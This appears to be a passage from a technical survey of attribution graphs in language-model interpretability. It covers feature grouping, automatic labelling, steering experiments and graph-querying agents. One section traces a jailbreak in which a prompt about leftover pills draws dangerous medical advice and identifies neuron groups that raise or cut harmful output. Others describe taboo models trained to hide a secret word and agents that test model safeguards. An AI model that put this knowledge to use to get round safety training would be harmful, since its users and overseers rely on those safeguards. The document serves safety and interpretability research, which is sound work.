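2. The inputs to that group include features that promote the names of capitals in general, which become "say a capital", and features for Texas.
3. The "say a capital" features lead back to features for the word "capital" in the prompt. The Texas features lead back to Dallas.

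This gives the two-step path through Texas.

A reader who stopped there would miss the shortcut, through which Dallas influences "Austin" without going through Texas. To find it, the reader has to check for direct connections as well as the chain that makes sense. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning exists alongside the shortcut. The Neuronpedia overview by Lindsey and colleagues reports both routes in Gemma 2 2B, for the slightly different prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

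Anyone can open an annotated graph of the original prompt for Gemma 2 2B. The link that Hanna and colleagues give for it contains five groups:

| Name of the group | Token where its features are active | Features | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| capital | "capital" | 5 | 1 to 15 |
| state | "state" | 2 | 0 and 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 6 | 4 to 20 |
| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 2 | 18 and 19 |
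| capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 4 | 7 to 21 |

The six Texas features are active on "Dallas", so the model has represented the state before it reaches the last word of the prompt. One of them, in layer 20, is active again on "is". The annotators pinned this second node too but left it out of the Texas group. They could treat the two nodes differently because a node stands for a feature at one position, and a feature may have different effects at different positions.

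These groups leave out a great deal. Birardi and Paulo calculate that the annotated version, with 21 pinned features, has a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30, so only 30% of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt entirely through pinned features. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to calculate such scores for their own simplified diagrams because the diagrams often omit necessary but "boring" features, such as those for "this is a math problem". Given the low replacement score, the diagram alone cannot show that the path through Texas accounts for most of the answer, though the score is not evidence against that path.

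### Why grouping is a judgement

Readers need to group features because transcoders often split a concept into more features than an explanation requires. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A reader who wants a single "say during" step therefore has to group several features that are each active on some of the prompts. The features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder can require more grouping.

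How to group features depends on what the reader wants to claim. In the acronym example, grouping the three "digital" features makes sense because it only matters that the word starts with D. On a prompt about the difference between digital cameras and digital media, the reader might have to keep the same three features separate. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar connections. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. They also include features with several unrelated meanings if one of them is relevant. In a graph about Michael Jordan, for example, they grouped a feature with others for Jordan even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

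In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported that they had tried clustering features by what each feature writes to the model and by its connections in the graph, and that no automated method covered all the groupings they needed. A clustering algorithm can measure how similar two features are, but somebody has to decide which similarity matters for the claim. Language models have since made automatic grouping more practical, partly because they can take the prompt into account.

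The choice of groups also changes the edges in the simplified diagram. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge from a source group S to a target group T as a weighted average:

edge(S→T) = Σ_t f_t · (Σ_s m_ts) / Σ_t f_t

The index t runs over the features in T and s over the features in S. m_ts is the share of t's input that comes from s, and f_t is the share that comes from outside t's own group. Features that get most of their input from other members of their group therefore get less weight.

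Suppose a graph has two Texas features. The first gets 0.6 of its input from Dallas features and none from the other Texas feature. The second gets 0.2 from Dallas features and 0.5 from the first Texas feature. If the reader groups the two, the edge from Dallas to Texas is

(1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47.

If the reader keeps the two Texas features separate, the diagram has edges of 0.6 and 0.2 from Dallas and an edge of 0.5 between the two features. A diagram that merges them also summarizes the stored numbers correctly, but it doesn't show that one Texas feature drives the other.

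Deciding what to leave out may be an even bigger judgement. Patel and colleagues looked at 15 graphs that people had annotated for circuit-tracer. On average, the annotators had sorted about 34 features into six or seven groups. That is roughly 6% of the 585 or so features in a graph after the pruning used in the study. For the Dallas prompt, people sorted 21 features into five groups, while a program by Birardi and Paulo, which also used results from extra prompts, sorted 458 into eight. Both versions have a Texas group, so two readings can differ a lot in detail and still agree on the most important step.

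Lindsey and colleagues call their published diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They publish the interactive graph alongside each diagram, so others can check what the diagram leaves out.

### Reading time and yield

Patel and colleagues say that annotating a graph in full can take one to two hours, and Birardi and Paulo say it takes an experienced reader about two hours. Both papers cite work led by Lindsey, so their figures are not independent. No published study seems to have timed a group of readers on the same graphs. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the interface takes some time to learn, so a beginner would presumably need longer.

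Readers also spend time on graphs that turn out not to be useful. At Lindsey and colleagues' success rate of about a quarter, a reader who spent one to two hours on every graph would need four to eight hours on average for each success. If the reader could recognise the unhelpful graphs and give up on them after ten minutes, the average would fall to about one and a half to two and a half hours. Lindsey and colleagues' figure is a rough estimate for prompts they chose themselves, so the rate could be quite different for a random sample of text.

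Some graphs omit the interesting part of the computation, so more time spent reading them does not help. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but this explains little. It does not show how the model used the repeated word "Aunt" to find the name, because that happens in the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. In the graph for a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The reader could see features related to refusal but could not trace where they came from.

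Lindsey and colleagues say that even their best case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the cases they publish are a biased sample. The one-quarter figure therefore measures how often experts found something they considered worth knowing, not how much of the model's behaviour they could explain.

### The open tools

On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the method's public release. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote circuit-tracer, and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built it into the website. Anthropic included graphs it had not yet analysed and invited the public to look for interesting circuits.

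Circuit-tracer runs on the user's own computer or a rented one. It can save the complete graph as it was before pruning. Training transcoders is too expensive for most users, so in practice the choice of model depends on which transcoders somebody has already published. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which belongs to a version of the library published from a copy of the original project, lists the following:

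| Model | Size | Transcoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion parameters | PLT and CLT |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | PLT and CLT |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | PLT |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | CLT |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | PLT |

Gemma 3 needs a slower part of the library that is still experimental. All of these models are open and much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

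Neuronpedia lets a user type a prompt and get a graph within seconds, with no programming. When Lin described the service in June 2025, it could do this only for Gemma 2 2B. By November it also supported the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 (Hanna et al., 2025). Users can also upload graphs made elsewhere, for other models or with other methods, if the files follow a standard format.

Neuronpedia also hosts the graphs from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anyone can browse them, but Anthropic has not released the model, so outside readers cannot suppress a feature in it or compute a graph for a new prompt, and must rely on what Anthropic stored.

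People can share their reading of a graph by copying its web address. The address of the annotated Dallas graph contains the pruning setting, the pinned nodes, and the names and members of the groups. It does not contain the annotators' reasons or the groupings they tried and rejected. Someone who opens the link can see what the annotators concluded and check it against the feature pages, but cannot tell how thoroughly they looked for alternatives.

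### Same evidence, different readings

Browsing a stored graph runs nothing new on the model, so two readers have the same evidence, but they can still disagree about what it means. Feature 5943 in layer 21 belongs to the group labelled "capital cities / say a capital city". Judging by its layer and number, it is also one of Lin's examples of automatic labelling. An older method described it as a mix of locations, political words and code, while a newer one, which took into account the tokens the feature promotes, labelled it "cities". If the feature promotes cities of any kind, it is weaker evidence that the model was specifically selecting a capital in the Dallas example.

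Experts also disagree when they judge features one at a time. In *DECODE* (2026), three experts each spent about two hours judging how well automatic explanations fitted a sparse autoencoder's features, and why some did not fit. They agreed that roughly half of the features were well explained and that the most common problem was noisy activation. They differed mainly over whether an explanation had missed something about syntax or something about context. Some of this difference comes from a classifier, which extended each expert's labels to features the expert had not inspected. Attribution graphs leave more room for disagreement because readers also have to choose which features to group and which paths to follow.

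More browsing can settle some of these disputes. For example, two readers who disagree about feature 5943 can check whether the tokens it promotes are all capitals. But readers can still agree on a wrong label, as Ameisen and colleagues found when they mislabelled features for addition from text examples alone. Browsing also can't show whether the model would still answer "Austin" with the Texas features suppressed. For Gemma 2 2B, readers can test this in a new round using the "Steer" button next to the pinned nodes on Neuronpedia.

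## Labelling and grouping features automatically

Annotating graphs by hand is slow, so researchers have written programs to do it. Three recent systems sort a graph's features into supernodes and name them. A fourth uses the graph's shape, without labelling features, to predict whether a line of code is correct. All four follow fixed steps, whereas agents such as Circuit Oracle choose their own questions about a stored graph.

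### What the labels are based on

Patel and colleagues use text that somebody has already stored for each feature. They give GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, five passages that activate the feature and lists of the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature in the pruned graph. It then sorts the descriptions in three passes:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes groups, leaving out features that seem irrelevant.
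2. It reads the rest in batches of 50 and assigns each feature to an existing group, leaves it out or, rarely, starts a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merges groups that mean the same thing, drops irrelevant groups and moves misplaced features.

The instructions cover many of the judgements that a human annotator makes. They separate "say X" features from features for X itself and rule out most groups for grammar or punctuation. They also make the level of detail depend on the prompt. For the Dallas question, features for neighbouring Southern states may share a group while Texas features get their own. The whole procedure costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for a graph with 585.

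GPT-5 mini receives the prompt and the three most likely next tokens, but not the graph's edges or each feature's layer and position. It could therefore infer that a question about Dallas should involve Texas. To discourage this, the instructions require group names to come from the feature descriptions.

Birardi and Paulo run the model on extra prompts instead. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five "probe prompts" with a similar structure but different content. For the Dallas question, one of these is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Software records where each feature is active on each probe, then applies the first of the following rules that fits.

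| Behaviour on the probes | Role | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peaks on the same single token in at least 80% of probes | Detects a token | A feature for "iPhone" |
| Peaks on function words such as "is", in layer 7 or later | Promotes a token ("say X") | A feature active on "is" before "founder" |
| Active across much of the text | Represents a relationship | A feature related to "capital" |
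| Most other patterns | Represents a concept | A feature for the painter Edward Hopper |

Features with the same role and name form a group. To name a "say X" feature, the software looks for a content word within seven tokens of the peak. A researcher can trace every label to a rule, but Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds by hand on pilot graphs. Changing any of the four main thresholds by 10% reclassified at most 1.5% of features. The list of 87 English function words matters more, since the groups for a French prompt were incoherent until they added French function words.

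Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use gradients. They work with neurons, as in their earlier paper on neuron circuits, and compute an "attribution profile" for each neuron on each prompt. The profile has an input part and an output part:

input attribution to token i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

output contribution to candidate token j = m · ∂logit_j/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation and x_i is the vector for token i. The input part divides the neuron's activation among the tokens of the prompt. The output part estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers the logit of each candidate next token. Stored passages are less informative because they highlight only the token on which a neuron is active. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

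Two neurons belong in the same group if both parts of their profiles are similar. Software measures the cosine similarity of the input parts, a, and of the output parts, c. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The software sets negative values to zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

Suppose two neurons respond to the same words, so a = 0.9, but have somewhat opposed effects on the output, so c = −0.2. An ordinary average would give them a similarity of 0.35. The harmonic mean gives 0, which keeps neurons with opposing effects apart. The software averages each pair's similarity over all the prompts where both neurons appear, then splits the neurons into a number of groups that the researchers choose. With 64 groups on questions about state capitals, 0.0% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite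 effects on the output, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a standard clustering method.

Language models then write the labels. An "explainer" proposes descriptions of a group, and a "simulator" predicts the group's profile from each description. Software keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values.

### How the labels compare with human ones

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with the human ones in 15 annotated graphs for Gemma 2 2B. In the feature detection test, a language model reads a description of a group and picks which of ten features belongs to that group. In the text detection test, it reads ten passages and picks the five that activate members of the group. In both tests, a language model writes the descriptions for both sets of groups.

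| Grouping | Average features grouped | Feature detection | Text detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The fairest comparison is with the top-50 setting, where the program groups about as many features as people do. There, the program leads by 14 points on feature detection and ties with people on text detection. Feature detection favours the program because it formed its groups by comparing the same kind of written descriptions that the test uses. A person may group two features because they have similar connections in the graph, even if their descriptions have little in common. Text detection uses the original passages, so the tie is probably a better guide than the 14-point lead.

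The 93.4% score is also less impressive than it looks, because the wrong options in the test are features left out of every group. If an annotator groups six Texas features and ignores a seventh, the seventh can appear as a wrong option that fits the label perfectly. A program that sorts every feature leaves few ungrouped features that fit a label. This could explain why the score stays between 81% and 83% when the program sorts the top 50, 100, 150 or 200 features, then jumps when it sorts them all.

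The result does not seem to depend on the judge model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges, the automatic groups again led on feature detection. On text detection, the human groups scored about a point higher with Haiku as judge.

Arora and colleagues compared an expert's descriptions with the explainer's for the same eight groups, which people had made for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. The average correlation between predicted and real values was 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the explainer on input attributions, and 0.65 and 0.81 on output contributions. But the software kept the best of 20 descriptions from the explainer, as chosen by the same simulator that produced the final scores. A fairer test would let the expert write several descriptions too, or score the chosen descriptions on new prompts.

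### Coherent labels can miss the mechanism

These scores support the claim that automatic groups are about as interpretable as human ones. They don't show that the automatic groups are as correct, because a label can fit the features in its group perfectly without explaining anything about how the model reached its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues later ran their program on about 200 addition problems, and only 12 of the 1,885 groups it produced had names that described any arithmetic mechanism. About 65% had names that described tokens in the problem, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and another 29% had names that described outputting a number.

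Yet feature detection was 87% and text detection 70% on 20 of these graphs. It is easy to match passages to a group called "digit 4", but the label doesn't help explain how the model adds. Gemma 2 2B may not add in the same way as Claude, so some graphs may lack the steps that the program failed to name. Even so, the labels didn't reveal any other way the model adds.

Better evidence might have helped. Arora and colleagues computed profiles for 10,000 addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B and plotted which problems each group contributed to. One group, labelled "sums near 42", was active mainly when the sum was close to 40 or 140. Five passages of ordinary text are unlikely to reveal a pattern like that. But the two studies used different models and units, so the number of examples may not be the only reason their results differ.

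Detection scores also don't measure whether any groups are missing. To check for that, researchers need questions where they already know what a good annotation should contain. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. Their program produced a group for the right state or country for 97 of them. They inspected the other three graphs and found that two contained relevant features the program had missed, while the third had no relevant features.

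Patel and colleagues repeated the exercise with neurons to test whether the method works without a transcoder. The program grouped 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For a question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons. They take this as a sign that many neurons have no clear meaning. Part of the gap arises because they gave the program about 150 neurons per graph but only about 45 features. It grouped slightly more neurons (32) than features (27).

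### Testing the labels by intervention

If a group represents Texas, changing its activation should change the answer in a predictable way. Patel and colleagues tested the middle-step groups with constrained patching, which delays knock-on effects until after a chosen layer. Suppressing a group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it, both on questions the model had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong.

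Birardi and Paulo ran a harder test of whether changing the groups could produce a specific new answer. For example, they asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, which is in Indiana. When they suppressed the groups for Indiana and its capital and amplified groups from the graph of a similar question about Minnesota, the model's answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. The full paper reports 44,596 such interventions, while their conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports 45,596.

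They compared the labelled groups with two controls. The random control used the same number of features from the same layers, but from outside the relevant groups. The influence control ignored the labels and used the most influential features in each graph, up to the same total influence. The table shows how often each produced the intended answer.

| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random control | Influence control |
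| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of a state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The differences are very large except for painters, where the influence control covered only 56 pairs and its difference from the labelled groups could be due to chance. One of the control figures for state capitals must be wrong or use a different scoring rule, because the score given for the best of several random sets is lower than the 4.6% average that the paper gives elsewhere for single random sets. Even 4.6% would be far below 72.8%.

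The labelled figures also come from the best of many attempts. Each question involves three kinds of group, such as city, state and capital, and the authors tried swapping all seven combinations. If a swap failed, they tried other strengths. When they swapped all three kinds at the standard strength, the success rates were only 31.4%, 6.7%, 23.5% and 4.4%, in the order of the table. They tried three sets of features for the random control and one for the influence control, with the same search over strengths.

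A smaller experiment suggests that the extra attempts don't explain the result. It used Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as a source. The model switched to Austin for 38 states with the features a person had labelled for Dallas, and for 40 with the automatic groups. When the authors shuffled the labels on the human-selected features and again tried all the combinations and strengths, the model never switched, so knowing which feature belonged to which group was essential.

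The automatic groups needed many more features to do as well as the human ones, with an average of 97 amplified at a time compared with 4. The test compared automatic and human groups only on the Dallas side, because both versions used automatic groups for the source states.

Removing the original answer was much easier than producing a new one. On state capitals, the random features removed the original answer 83% of the time, compared with 93% for the labelled groups. On the other three kinds of question, the random features removed it more often than the labelled groups did. Almost any disruption to the model can remove the original answer, so Patel and colleagues' suppression result is weak evidence for their labels, although they changed fewer features and changed them more gently. The rise in the correct answer when they doubled a group is better evidence.

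Some of Birardi and Paulo's failed swaps suggest that the labels were wrong. When they tried to switch from the founder of the company behind Windows to the founder of Oculus, they amplified the "company" group for Oculus, and the model began writing about the Rift, an Oculus product. The group seems to have represented the product more than the company. In another swap, amplifying a Kansas group produced Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. Both labels had looked reasonable on the probes.

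### When a label predicts the wrong effect

Arora and colleagues steered their groups one at a time. Before steering, Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Suppressing the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, and suppressing "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%. Both effects fit the labels. Steering the other 23 groups had much smaller effects, and many of those groups had labels for unrelated places, such as "Hawaii Hilo".

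They then studied a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. In this prompt, an impatient user asks about leftover pills, and the model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. They traced more than 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They suppressed or doubled each group on the original prompt, sampled 50 responses each time, and used a language model to judge whether the advice was harmful. Without any intervention, 28% of responses were judged harmful.

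| Label | Harmful when suppressed | Harmful when doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |

The "pills safety redirect" group behaves as its label suggests. The label "ridiculous-to-introductory" is obscure, but it correctly identifies "ridiculous" as the word in the prompt that activates the group. The jailbreak worked more often on prompt variants where this group contributed more. These results are useful because they identify two small sets of neurons (13 and 23) that strongly affect whether the model gives dangerous advice.

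Two of the other labels imply the opposite of what happened. Suppressing the group labelled "medication safety deflection" should make harmful answers more common, but it eliminated them. Doubling the "safety refusal trigger" group should make harmful answers rarer, but they more than doubled. The standard errors are about 6 percentage points or less, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance. Arora and colleagues think the "urgent medication reminders" group actually handles following instructions in general.

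In one of the addition problems, 18 + 24, the top answer stayed 42 whichever group was suppressed or doubled. Suppressing a group for even sums made 41 and 43 a little more likely, as expected from its label. But 42 was slightly less likely when the "sums near 42" group was doubled than when it was suppressed. The model may add using several overlapping methods, with the others compensating when one changes. In that case, a weak effect would not show whether a label is right or wrong.

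### Searching many graphs

Cheap labels let researchers search for interesting graphs without choosing the prompts by hand. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages that Gemma 2 2B continued correctly without giving the next word too high a probability. Their program annotated all the graphs, which would cost around $50 at about 5 cents each. A larger language model, GPT-5.4, then rated each graph for signs of hidden intermediate steps, competing answers, abstraction, unexpected mechanisms and other notable structure. Patel and colleagues reviewed ten graphs themselves and considered two interesting.

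In one example, the passage was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Many active features related to rivers, although the passage doesn't mention water. When the authors let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so they suggest that it was planning ahead. A simpler possibility is that the features represent what the passage is already about, since highways often follow rivers. Suppressing the features would at least show whether "Fork" depends on them.

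The other interesting graph was for a sentence about a film that ended with "the Academy Award for Best". The model predicted "Animated", but the graph also contained groups for documentaries and other kinds of film. This suggests that the model computes several possible answers in parallel, although the presence of these groups doesn't show how much each one matters.

Two out of ten is a low yield for the top 1% of the graphs, slightly below the one-quarter success rate of Lindsey and colleagues, who chose their own prompts and studied a more capable model. Some interesting graphs may have gone unnoticed, since nobody checked a sample of the other 990. GPT-5.4's instructions also used published findings, such as the hidden Texas step, as examples of what to look for, which probably makes the search better at finding more cases of known mechanisms than new mechanisms. Because GPT-5.4 was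 given group names and feature descriptions rather than the edges, any mistake in the labels carried over into its ratings.

### Predictions from graphs that nobody reads

A graph can also be useful without labels. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, had a version of Gemma 2 2B solve basic programming tasks in Python, Java and C++, and computed a graph for each line of code. Software turned each graph into a list of numbers, including the number of active features, how densely the nodes are connected, and how much influence passes through a few central nodes. One of these numbers compares the edges that start at error nodes with those that start at features:

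η = (sum of |edges from error nodes|) / (sum of |edges from features|)

A high η means that error nodes drive much of the computation. He and colleagues trained a classifier, built from many small decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether a line is correct. They report that it did better than methods based on the model's confidence or its internal activations, and that the signal appeared in all three languages. They also report correcting some faulty code by intervening on nodes in the graph.

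The classifier learned from labels by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which judged whether each line was correct by reading it. Running the code would have been more reliable, and the classifier may have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes. It may also partly be detecting how hard a line is to write. Some lines are trivial and almost always correct, and their graphs could look different just because the lines are easy. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same line would help separate the effect of correctness from that of difficulty.

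The graphs for correct and incorrect lines differ only modestly. The number of active features, for instance, differed by about half a standard deviation, so the two distributions overlap heavily. The classifier has to combine many weak signals, which makes it hard to tell from a prediction what went wrong. It could still help decide which lines to check, since that does not require explaining the error.

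### What each system needs and how many rounds it takes

The four systems need different things beyond the graph, but all can produce their labels or predictions after one round. The table gives the minimum number of rounds, which may be fewer than the authors used.

| System | What it needs beyond the graph | Rounds before any intervention | Rounds with interventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and colleagues | Stored passages for each feature | 1 | 2 |
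| Birardi and Paulo | Model runs on four or five probes | 1 | 2, or up to 8 with the full search |
| ADAG | Profiles from a set of related prompts | 1 | 2 |
| CodeCircuit | Training examples marked correct or incorrect | 1 | At least 2 |

Birardi and Paulo's probes don't add a round because they depend on the original prompt, not its graph. Software could run them alongside the graph and save every feature's activation. Similarly, Arora and colleagues choose all their prompts before computing any profiles. But someone with only one stored graph could use just Patel and colleagues' labelling method, since the other two need new runs of the model.

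The search over strengths is the only part that needs many rounds. After a failed swap, Birardi and Paulo try a fixed list of seven strengths. If none works, they find the range where the model's output changes fastest and narrow it in six more steps, each of which depends on the one before. As in ACDC, all these choices follow a fixed rule.

This search added little. Trying all seven combinations of groups at the standard strength, which could be done in a single batch, gave success rates of 69.8% for capitals, 76.7% for authors, 41.7% for founders and 13.3% for painters. Searching for better strengths raised these by 3.0, 1.1, 0 and 5.6 percentage points, respectively. Across the whole study, 93% of the search's successes came from the fixed list, which could also have been run as one batch, and the other 7% came from the six dependent steps.

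## Agents that question a stored graph

An agent, unlike a labelling program, chooses what to look up next based on what it has just found, much as a human reader does. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), a paper that appeared at two workshops of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a system of such agents. A user asks a plain-English question about a language model, such as whether spurious features drive a prediction, and several language-model agents look for the answer in an attribution graph.

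### How Circuit Oracle works

The agents explore the graph through tool calls, which are requests that a language model sends to other software. One call might return the strongest inputs to a node. The agent then picks one and requests its inputs. Each step along an edge is a hop, so an agent tracing "Austin" back through Texas to Dallas would need at least two hops.

Tan and colleagues use off-the-shelf language models as agents and adapt them to each task with a "skill", a written prompt paired with the tools for that task. A new task therefore requires a new prompt and perhaps a new tool, but no training. One of the tools steers transcoder features in the model being studied. Agents without a steering tool can only read the stored graph, so whoever writes the skill decides whether they can run experiments.

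The three tasks are detecting spurious features in probe circuits, finding a secret that a model has learned to keep, and using causal interventions to test a model's safeguards. The abstract says that the system "is comparable to or exceeds" baselines that were built for each task and do not use the graph. It gives no scores and does not name the models. "Comparable" could include slightly worse results, so the graph may have added nothing on some of the tasks.

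### Spurious features in probe circuits

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, from a model's activations. It computes

score = w · x + b,

where x is the residual stream at some layer, and researchers fit the direction w and the constant b to labelled examples. A feature is spurious if it helps on those examples for the wrong reason. If most of the toxic examples happen to mention football, the probe may come to rely on a feature for football.

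A probe circuit is a graph that explains a probe's score instead of a next token. The calculation is nearly the same, except that the backward pass starts from the probe's weight vector w. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces probes with attribution graphs, and its results suggest that an agent could check some probes much more easily than others. For example, two first-layer features carry most of the signal for the paper's toxicity probe. An agent could find them by ranking the probe's inputs, but would then have to judge whether they respond to toxicity or only to certain words.

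Sentiment in film reviews is harder to capture with a list of features. The features that best tracked the sentiment probe's score had a correlation of only 0.54 with it. The study suggests this is because sentiment depends on whole sentences, including negation and metaphor. An agent that relied on the list would miss part of what the probe uses.

Even a clear graph may not show whether a feature is spurious. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* found a few features for a neutral, analytic or factual tone that counted against toxicity and in favour of reasoning or truthfulness. People can lie in a factual tone, so such a feature looks spurious in a probe for truthfulness, but tone is arguably part of what the researchers want a toxicity probe to measure.

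Some patterns also appear only when graphs are compared. One feature in layer 11 appeared in the graphs for 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the graphs for memorisation. An agent would need a collection of graphs to notice this, though software could compute them all in one round.

### Finding a secret word

For the second task, Tan and colleagues use "taboo" models, which are trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) reports detailed taboo results for an agent that has no attribution graph. Balasubramanian also co-wrote *Circuit Oracle*.

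The agent HARP uses a database of 26 million activations from one layer of a model, each stored with the text around it. Given a new activation, HARP looks up the most similar stored ones and reads the passages they came from. The agent is GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak OpenAI model.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different secret word, using ten prompts that asked for a hint. HARP received only activations, not the model's response. A guess counted as correct if it was the secret word or close in meaning, such as "music" for "song". In a second test, the models had learned to assume that the user was male or female without mentioning it. The table compares HARP with a sparse autoencoder and with an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations.

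| Method | Secret word | User's gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation oracle | 80% | 91% |
| HARP | 73% | 94% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 51% | 72% |

HARP made each guess at a secret word from a single lookup. Balasubramanian and Feizi overstate this result when they call it direct evidence that the activation oracle's advantage on the task comes largely from retrieval, since two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. The result still matters for Circuit Oracle, because if one lookup in a database without edges usually finds the secret word, success on this task is weak evidence that following paths through a graph is useful.

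### Which tool calls run the model

Some tool calls only retrieve or rearrange stored data, while others run the model again.

| Tool call | System | New model run? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow edges between nodes | Circuit Oracle | No |
| Steer transcoder features | Circuit Oracle | Yes |
| Look up similar activations | HARP | No |
| Average, subtract or project stored vectors | HARP | No |
| Get activations for text the agent has written | HARP | Yes |

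Testing safeguards is the only one of Circuit Oracle's three tasks that requires new runs by definition. An agent can look for spurious features or a secret word just by reading the stored graph, although steering could help it check the answer.

HARP's tasks also differ in whether they require running the model. HARP finds secret words by reading stored data. To detect a named concept, it writes near-identical sentences with and without the concept, runs the model on them, and subtracts one set's average activation from the other's to get a direction for the concept. It detects the user's gender the same way.

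These new runs seem worthwhile. In a test with ten concepts, Balasubramanian and Feizi included texts closely related to a concept that did not contain it. HARP's direction scored a real example of the concept above one of these texts about 86% of the time, compared with 76% for the activation oracle and 69% for the sparse autoencoder. Each concept had only two to eight such texts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

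Running the model on new sentences is easier than intervening on it, because the agent only has to record activations, but the agent still needs access to the model.

### Many calls in few rounds

HARP's method for listing the main concepts in a passage shows how long a chain of reading can become without adding a round. Software first averages the activations over the whole passage to get a vector a. HARP then repeats the following steps until it has five concepts:

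1. It looks up stored activations similar to a and reads their passages.
2. It picks out a theme, such as music, and averages the matching activations to get a direction u of length 1.
3. It removes that direction by computing a′ = a − (u · a)u.
4. It looks up a′ and accepts the concept only if the theme has disappeared from the results.

Five concepts take at least six lookups, and each lookup after the first depends on earlier ones. Yet the run that produced *a* is the only new model run. HARP may also write comparison texts to decide between two hypotheses, and running the model on those would add a round.

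The order of the lookups can affect which concepts the agent lists, even though the stored data stays the same. Suppose the directions for music and songs have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the agent finds music first and removes its direction, the songs direction keeps only 60% of its length, so the agent may never notice songs as a separate concept. Edges in an attribution graph do not have this problem, because looking up one leaves the others unchanged.

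An agent with a steering tool can also make many calls in few rounds. If it makes 40 lookups in a graph and then steers ten features from a single list, it makes at least 41 calls but uses only two rounds, one for the graph and one for the steering. If it steers the ten features one at a time and uses each result to choose the next, it uses eleven rounds.

An agent like HARP makes one call, reads the result and then decides on the next, so it would probably run experiments one at a time even when it could have planned them together. A tool that accepts a list of interventions would make it easier to run experiments in batches.

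Agents make rounds easier to count because software can log every call. HARP, for example, returns its reasoning and tool calls along with its answer. But a log can make an agent look more adaptive than it is. Balasubramanian and Feizi say that HARP mostly follows the guidelines in its skill, so a person had already made many of the choices that appear in the log.

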